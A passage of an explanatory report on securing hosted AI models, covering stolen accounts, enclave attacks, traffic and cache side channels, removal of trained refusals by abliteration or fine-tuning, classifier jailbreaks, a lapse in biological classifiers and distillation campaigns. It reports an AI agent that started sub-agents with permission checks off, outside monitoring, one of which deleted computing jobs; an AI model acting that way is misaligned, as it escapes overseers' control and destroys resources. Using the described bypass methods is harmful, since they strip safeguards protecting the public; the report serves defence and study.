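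A stolen account also hides who is using the model. If someone asks for help with a crime through a company's open chatbot, the request appears in the provider's records under the company's name. Checking customers' identities won't reveal the person responsible, and blocking the account would punish the victim. If a stolen server runs an open-weight model, there may be no provider to notice the request.

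Keys for cloud accounts can be worth more than access to a model, because they may give access to a company's databases and other servers. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of hijacked computers that looks for AI servers and copies the keys it finds on them. In July 2026, its operator's control panel showed a count of 3,811 different AWS keys. That figure may be exaggerated, since other numbers on the panel were inconsistent, with 17,700 installations of the malware in total but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours.

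XLab, the research group that found the network, also recorded the attacks. Although the attacker was looking for AI servers, about 53% of the attack traffic targeted Docker and Jenkins, two ordinary tools for running and building software. Less than 1% used a method that XLab linked to MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Securing only the AI programs on a server would have left it open to most of these attacks.

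## Confidential computing, which hides weights and prompts from the hosting provider

A developer that runs its model on rented machines has to trust the operator with its weights, and users have to trust the same operator with their prompts. Confidential computing reduces the need for this trust by running the model in a protected area of the hardware that the operator is not supposed to be able to read, even though the operator owns the server and controls its operating system.

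In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the developer, the user and the hosting provider each treat the other two as possible attackers. All three assume that an attacker may control everything outside the protected area, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage.

### From encrypted weights to an encrypted answer

The process has seven steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them. The files can sit in ordinary cloud storage because they are useless without the key.
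2. The server starts a protected area. The processor blocks the rest of the machine from reading its memory, and switches off the debugging tools that could show what the program is doing.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it. This signed statement is called an attestation. It also includes a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the protected area can decrypt.
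4. The protected program sends the attestation to the service that holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are correct, it encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.
6. The user's device also checks an attestation, then encrypts the prompt for the protected area.
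7. The model produces an answer, and the program encrypts it before sending it out.

The GPU is a separate device, so it needs its own protection. NVIDIA's recent data centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. But Jain and colleagues point out that this mode protects the GPU's memory only by controlling who may read it. The weights there are unencrypted, because the GPU reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who could probe the memory directly could still copy them, which is one reason Jain and colleagues developed their software for scrambling the weights in memory.

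Confidential computing also slows the service down. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work reporting an added delay of about 10% to 20%. They say the delay has limited the use of confidential computing where speed matters, and that most inference still runs without it.

### How AWS does it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing. In Amazon's version, AWS Nitro Enclaves, the developer packs the program and everything it needs into an image file and records the file's fingerprint. A loader on the rented machine starts the protected area, or enclave, from that file. The enclave can communicate only through a relay on the same machine, which connects it to approved services.

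AWS's key service can itself check an enclave's attestation, so the developer can write a rule that releases the key only to an enclave with the right fingerprint. AWS has published a sample project that runs a language model this way. In the sample, the user's software encrypts each prompt using the key service, and only the enclave has permission to decrypt it.

The developer still has to trust AWS, which runs both the machines and the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider in this position could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A developer can avoid this by running its own key service, but then it has to write the software that checks attestations, and a mistake there could give the key to an attacker's program. At SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key created and kept inside the enclave. That is difficult in some current systems because the enclave has no permanent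 storage, so the key would disappear at every shutdown.

### One protected area for two secrets

Confidential computing can protect both weights and prompts because inference needs them in readable form in the same place. A service can also protect only one of them. For example, if the provider decrypts prompts at its entry point before passing them to the protected area, it can read the prompts but not the weights.

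Protecting both the weights and the prompts is harder because the developer wants to know that the program won't leak the weights, and the user wants to know that it won't save the prompts. An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all the parties inspect the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file and can check that it matches the one on the server. Without a reproducible build, a developer that compiled the program could secretly add a function that records prompts, and a cloud company that compiled it could add one that copies the weights.

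If an inference program in the protected area has a flaw like the ones in LMCache, an intruder who exploits it may be able to read the decrypted weights and prompts. The attestation would still look normal, because the flawed program is the approved one. An attacker might also start an old version with a known flaw. If the key service still accepts that version's fingerprint, it will send the key, so developers have to withdraw approval from old versions.

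Confidential computing doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to cause harm, and it can make such use harder to detect. Safeguard classifiers can still check requests if they run inside the protected area, but the provider's staff can't read conversations to review them. AWS's current terms for Claude Fable 5 allow it to keep prompts for its staff to review, which it couldn't do if it hid all prompts from itself.

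### Reading protected memory with a cheap circuit board

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors that provide confidential computing. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the interposer did | What the attack broke |
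|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Recorded encrypted data on its way to and from memory | SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirected memory addresses so that the attacker could reach protected data | SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Recorded encrypted data, as in WireTap | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

All three attacks require access to the inside of the server. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of its inventors work. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device behaves normally until someone flips a switch. KU Leuven gave data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might get access, and said the attack leaves no trace.

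TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An outside hacker would find it hard to get both kinds of access, but a hosting provider already has them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

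The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker who can't decrypt the data can still see when a value is repeated. When Intel's software signs an attestation, its secret key determines which entries it reads from a small table of numbers. Chuang and colleagues worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted, watched which ones the software read, and recovered the key from a single signature.

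With this key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a false attestation for any software on any computer. They ran a language model's user interface and a programming tool without protection, and both passed the checks for Intel's and NVIDIA's confidential computing. For the NVIDIA check, they presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. An attacker could use the same method to get a key service to release the key to a model's weights, or to get a user's device to encrypt prompts so that the attacker's machine could decrypt them. Chuang and colleagues did not steal a commercial model. To steal one, an attacker would also need to obtain the encrypted weights and reach the key service.

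The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel pointed to a 2021 publication that said so, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities. It said that an extra integrity check on some newer processors could help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the same position on physical attacks. AMD planned no fixes, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to the news site Wombatech (2025).

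In December 2025, AMD released fixes for another flaw that required physical access, even though it considered that flaw out of scope too, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update, Chuang and colleagues report, so those processors will probably stay vulnerable to TEE.fail.

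Confidential computing on these chips makes it harder for a remote intruder or an ordinary administrator to read a customer's data. Many customers also want protection from the hosting provider itself, but they still have to trust whoever controls the building. RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 call for a protected area that resists physical attacks, which these chips don't provide.

Some services have since begun checking where a processor is. Others are introducing lists of individual processors in secure buildings and sending secrets only to those. These checks can stop someone with a server at home from posing as a data centre, but they don't protect against a dishonest employee inside one.

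### Attacks by the host's own software

A hosting provider may be able to read users' prompts without opening the server. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used only software on the host to recover prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel TDX. They called the method TDXRay.

TDXRay targets the tokenizer, the program that turns a prompt into numbers for the model. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table in memory. The host can't read the table, but it can temporarily block parts of the memory and see which part the protected machine tries to use next. It then uses small timing differences to narrow the location to 64 bytes. Each piece of text has its own place in the table, so the sequence of locations reveals the prompt.

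*OTRO* (2026) reports that an attack exploiting a leak through the tokenizer reconstructed prompts more than 90% similar to the originals, and it proposes a tokenizer designed to prevent this. GPU protection doesn't stop the leak, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor. The attack reveals users' prompts but not the model's weights.

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned Intel and several companies that say they use confidential computing to keep users' prompts private, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers also built a tokenizer that makes the same pattern of lookups whatever the text is. It worked with the full vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.2 and added little time compared with how long the model took to answer. Developers can therefore fix this leak without waiting for new chips.

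Intel's stated protections also exclude this kind of leak. AMD's *TDXRay* likewise treats similar leaks on AMD's chips as excluded, and recommends writing code whose running time doesn't depend on secret data.

Other parts of the inference software can leak too. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes a way to extract tokens from protected machines when the inference software skips some of the model's calculations to save work. The host can see which memory pages the machine uses and which disk blocks it reads, and these can depend on the text.

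The software that sets up the protection is another target. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked on AMD's protected virtual machines. When a server starts, firmware controlled by the cloud provider configures the connections inside the processor and is supposed to lock the settings. Malicious firmware can leave them unlocked, which lets the host read protected memory and forge attestations. Intel's TDX also depends on a large body of code. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports bugs in that code and describes trying Google's Gemini as a tool for finding more.

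### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone watching a user's internet connection can learn about a conversation without access to the server. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not the size of each message or the time between messages, even if only the protected area can decrypt the text.

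When a service sends one token at a time, the message sizes reveal the length of each token. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text from these lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each message. Several providers now do this or send tokens in groups, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) concludes that the 2024 attack no longer works.

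In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft showed that an observer could still identify a conversation's topic from the pattern of packet sizes and timing. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart and tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen.

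The main score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The best scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This is much less certain than it sounds, because their percentages imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. If a test had produced even one false alarm, the same rate would give about 21 in 50,000 real conversations. The observer would find only one of the five conversations about the topic, so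 more than 95% of the alerts would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection.

Even with false alarms, the method could help a government choose whom to investigate, especially a government that can watch the same person over many conversations. The study tested only one topic and single questions, so it doesn't show how well the attack works on long conversations. More training data improved the classifiers, but they might do worse on the mixed traffic of a real network.

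They tested three defences. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or found that sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested, but users then see the answer arrive in larger chunks. Sending fake messages avoids the chunking but typically doubles or triples the traffic. They thought adding random text probably made the attack impractical with current methods, although it lowered the score by less than five points.

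The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Other providers declined to act or never replied. The main results all predate these fixes.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found similar leaks in services without such defences. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, they recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open-weight models. From the encrypted traffic alone, they could tell which of six kinds of request a user had made 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% by guessing, and could identify the model with 97.7% accuracy. They ran the models on their own server, so their results don't show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

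### Finding other people's prompts in a shared cache

One customer may be able to learn about another's prompt from how quickly the service responds, because a server starts answering sooner when it can reuse results from its KV cache. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at the start of someone else's prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent the same text, and the attacker can then try to extend the guess a little at a time. Running the model in a protected area doesn't prevent this if customers share a cache inside it.

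Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and measured the time until the first token arrived. Because the letters were random, the second prompt was very unlikely to match anything else in the cache. They took 250 of these measurements and compared them with 250 for completely new prompts.

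Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. At OpenAI and Azure, the affected model turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within the same organisation. After Gu and colleagues reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

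Detecting a shared cache is easier than reading someone's prompt, which requires good guesses and works best when prompts follow a predictable pattern. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, reports that an earlier attack, InputSnatch, recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical test.

A busy server also makes the timing harder to read. Abu Bakar tested a small DeepSeek model on a server shared with real users. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the timing signal scored 0.65 under normal traffic and as low as 0.53 with added requests. On a pair of connected machines, the timing difference between cached and new prompts was much clearer at first but shrank by about 85% under load. Attacks tested on quiet servers may therefore look more dangerous than they are, but Abu Bakar does not consider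 heavy traffic a defence, since some signal remains.

*Mirage* (2026) notes that the simplest fix is to stop customers from reusing each other's cached results. But this makes the server repeat work. A system called SafeKV separates only text that seems private. Abu Bakar cites tests on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model in which SafeKV reduced the extra delay before the first token from about 50% to 12%. SafeKV stopped more than 94% of attacks on average, but it has to judge correctly which text is private. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes giving each customer's cached results a separate cryptographic identity, so that another customer's prompt can't match them.

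A provider can separate customers only if it can tell them apart. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, normally uses its own account with each one, so the host sees all of OpenRouter's users as a single customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found that none of them shared cached results between accounts that connected directly. When the same test went through OpenRouter, all three shared cached results between different users.

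At Groq, the attacker didn't need to time the responses, because Groq reports how many tokens came from the cache. These counts showed a match in every test between two OpenRouter users. The match rate at OpenAI was 4.8%. The sharing stopped when users gave OpenRouter their own keys for each provider, but they lost some of the service's convenience and price advantages. Fahey first reported the problem in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey gave it access.

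## Safeguards that run outside the weights, as in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The difference is that Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic lifts the relevant ones for Mythos 5.

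These safeguards greatly change what a customer can do. In one test, Anthropic gave its models crashes found in the Firefox browser and asked them to write working exploits, programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's code. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. At launch, when Fable 5's safeguards detected such a task, they normally passed it to Opus 4.8, so the customer got roughly that model's hacking abilities. But Fable 5 runs on the same weights as Mythos 5, so someone who stole them from a Fable server would have Mythos 5.

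### What is in the weights and what is in the service

Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so any copy of them has the same tendency to refuse. Most of the other protections run in the serving stack.

Fable 5's check for hacking has two stages. All traffic is first screened by a probe, a simple detector that reads the numbers the model computes as it works. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an Opus model and the user gets a notice. Customers who call the model from their own programs get an error that includes a reason, unless they have turned on automatic fallback.

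Blocking is the strongest response to a single request. If someone seems to be producing spam or malware, Anthropic can also add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer, and can take action against the account.

| Protection | Where it is | Does a stolen copy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Weights | Yes, until the thief removes them |
| Probe and safeguard classifiers | Serving stack | No |
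| Fallback to a weaker model | Serving stack | No |
| Instructions added to risky prompts | Serving stack | No |
| Checks on who may use Mythos 5 | Serving stack | No |
| Logs, investigations and bans | Serving stack | No |

Keeping safeguards outside the weights lets Anthropic sell the same model to two groups on different terms and correct a safeguard without retraining the model. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for the classifier and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Another safeguard, meant to stop people from using Fable to develop competing frontier models, originally made the model less helpful without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced it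 with a visible fallback within days of the launch, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

### What a thief leaves behind

Someone running a stolen copy of a model has no account for Anthropic to ban, and Anthropic cannot read their prompts. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of using Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritising this.

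The thief would still have the trained refusals, but these are easy to remove. One method, called abliteration, needs a few hundred prompts and a single GPU. The thief runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts and compares its internal numbers to find the pattern associated with refusal. He then edits a few blocks of weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern. He doesn't need to train the model on harmful material.

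Developers have looked for ways to make refusals harder to remove, for example by spreading them over more of the model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with their predecessors and found that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove. It also cites an attempt to strengthen a model with 7 billion weights through extra safety training. The training moved the pattern for refusing to an earlier layer but left it about as simple as before.

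Further training can also undo a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment that did this to a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that training on examples with no harmful content lowered the safety scores of the open models tested by over 60% on average.

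That second result is also a problem for hosted models, because some providers let customers train a private version of a model without seeing its weights. A provider that screens the training examples for harmful content would find nothing to reject. But it can still run its classifiers on the private version's answers and delete that version if a customer misuses it.

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models that are probably much smaller than Mythos 5, and none of it shows how well Claude's refusals would hold up. But for many tasks, a thief might not need to remove the refusals. The Firefox result came from Mythos 5 after its safety training, with only the outside safeguards turned off. A thief could tell the model that his own hacking was the same kind of test.

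A thief might also find a copy of the model that lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic made a "helpful-only" version of this kind from an earlier snapshot to measure the model's most dangerous abilities, and expected that version's dangerous abilities to be about the same as the final model's. A company that makes such versions has to guard them at least as carefully as the model it sells.

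### Eleven months without biological classifiers

A safeguard controlled by a setting can fail if the setting is wrong. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its August 2026 risk report. When it first released models with classifiers to block biological weapons content, in May 2025, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the outside vendors' workers who rate and test its models. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. The gap lasted until April 2026, and by then roughly 50,000 people had generated about 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reported.

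The vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even an attacker with basic technical training. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people try to provoke harmful answers so the developer can fix weaknesses. Anthropic had listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers among its protections in its February 2026 report.

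The same setting switched off the logging of suspicious traffic. With logs, a reviewer might have noticed that many dangerous requests were getting answers. Without them, a reviewer could easily have mistaken the lack of records for good behaviour by the workers. The setting did not alter the weights, so any refusals the models had learned were still in place.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. Sonnet marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had either a good or a bad purpose.

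This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the models to plan a biological attack. It is weaker evidence that nobody did so covertly, by splitting the work into questions that each looked harmless or by hiding among the red-teamers. The red-teamers' job was to ask for dangerous information, and staff read only a small sample of their flagged conversations.

Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. thezvi disputes that general assumption, because someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. Short conversations also don't rule out sustained use. The totals average about 2,700 exchanges per person, so many workers could have returned to a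 subject repeatedly.

The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. If a similar gap occurred among Fable 5's customers, the 30-day retention period might leave only the final month of transcripts to review.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it retroactively raised that rating to "low". It had found no evidence of harm, but the earlier report had not considered the vendors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar gaps. The size of the change is hard to judge because, as thezvi points out, there is no strict boundary between "very low" and "low".

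Another incident in the August report supports the worry about other gaps. An employee whose AI use was outside Anthropic's automated monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, also outside the monitoring. One of them deleted many computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic has since said it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

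### The contractors' API key

The contractors who obtained an API key in April 2026 got it through the same vendors' platforms. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public because of its hacking abilities, without classifiers to block biological requests. The contractors therefore had a more powerful model than ordinary customers, with fewer safeguards. But they were using it on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could review the logs afterwards.

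Anthropic's 90-minute response began only once it knew about the problem. According to The Next Web, the way in had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted Anthropic. Without the tip, the contractors might have kept their access for much longer. Ending the access also couldn't recover the answers they had already received. thezvi thought it unlikely that anyone had used the key for biological weapons and worried more that someone had collected answers to train another model.

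### Getting past safeguards that work as designed

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It can sometimes work even when nobody has broken into the server and all the classifiers are running, so better server security does not prevent it. thezvi suspects that some people who say they got past Anthropic's classifiers may instead have found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

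Safeguard bypasses are hard to prevent because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard by asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could find the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. The technique therefore did not give anyone abilities that only Mythos had.

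Anthropic tries to block all requests in some categories, such as writing ransomware. For Fable 5 it also blocks work that security professionals do every day, such as breaking into a system with its owner's permission, because the classifier can't verify who is asking or whether the owner has agreed. Around these categories it blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, as the biology classifier did.

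Tests of the hacking safeguards before launch had very different results. In a public contest with cash rewards, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past safeguards on Opus 4.8 that were similar to Fable's. Anthropic estimated that this took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all hacking tasks, and only two attempts succeeded on a single task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked Fable's own safeguards and within hours had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long one.

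The institute's result is the better guide to what a skilled attacker could do, because even many attempts by less skilled people are weak evidence of what the best attackers can achieve. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but they may not hold out longer. It therefore relies on finding and blocking jailbreaks quickly, which is one reason it requires data retention for Fable. Some attacks also become visible only when investigators compare many requests that each look harmless alone.

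Hosting the model also lets Anthropic withdraw it. On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

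Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, then brought Fable back with a new classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers found. Neither the shutdown nor the classifier would have affected a stolen copy of the weights.

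Attackers may soon need less time to find new jailbreaks. In October, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on its biological classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks to months.

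## Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can copy much of what a hosted model does without breaking into anything. It sends the model a large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The model that answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. A typical campaign has five steps:

1. The copier collects prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as programming.
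2. It sends them to the teacher, usually through many accounts, and saves the answers along with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
3. It throws out bad answers and puts the rest into a standard format.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text token by token (supervised fine-tuning).
5. It often adds reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

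Securing the weights doesn't prevent someone from copying a model through its public interface, because the copier trains on the model's answers and never touches the weights. An egress limit high enough to let customers receive answers also lets the copier receive them. Inference verification doesn't detect the copying, because the answers really did come from the model. A secure server even helps the copier, since answers altered by an intruder would make worse training data.

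### The campaigns of 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale since at least late 2024. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

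Anthropic published its own account the same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven companies, including five of the agencies' six, and gave figures for five of the seven:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
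| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Captured Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

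Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and used the responses to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

Even this campaign was small compared with the traffic of a large service. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million of them would total about 600 gigabytes of text. The example service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out that much in under four hours.

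The copiers' own customers lost some privacy. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers thought they were using those companies' models, but some of their requests went to Claude, where Anthropic could see them. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

### How Anthropic traces a campaign

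Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then resell the access. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and other signs that accounts belong to the same proxy network, then tries to trace the traffic to one organisation. It also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

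Checking accounts one at a time would miss much of this. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's accounts were busier, but at the campaign's peak each averaged about one request every 100 seconds, a rate that a programmer's AI agent could easily match.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check them without its logs. Proxy networks also serve several companies at once. Some of the accounts Alibaba used had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account alone doesn't show which company a request came from.

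Some copiers don't need accounts because they can get transcripts of other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, probably to collect them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the trade in transcripts harder to stop than direct attacks.

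### What is disputed

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the agencies' warning in September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

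Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In September OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, but did not say how many succeeded and was not sure that a single group was responsible.

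Others object to treating distillation as theft, because AI companies do it all the time. Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as the policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate, and academics often distil commercial models. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation through closed models' interfaces a long-standing grey area, and says that Elon Musk's xAI has distilled OpenAI's models.

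This argument is a good reason not to ban the technique, but it doesn't excuse stolen payment cards, false identities or forwarding customers' private data without telling them. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation covers only campaigns that are covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale.

Accounts also differ on how much the copying helps. According to CyberScoop, the US agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that it helps mainly early on, when a developer trains a model to imitate good reasoning, and that it adds much less to reinforcement learning, where a company needs its own tasks and computing power.

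### Reasoning that moved between models

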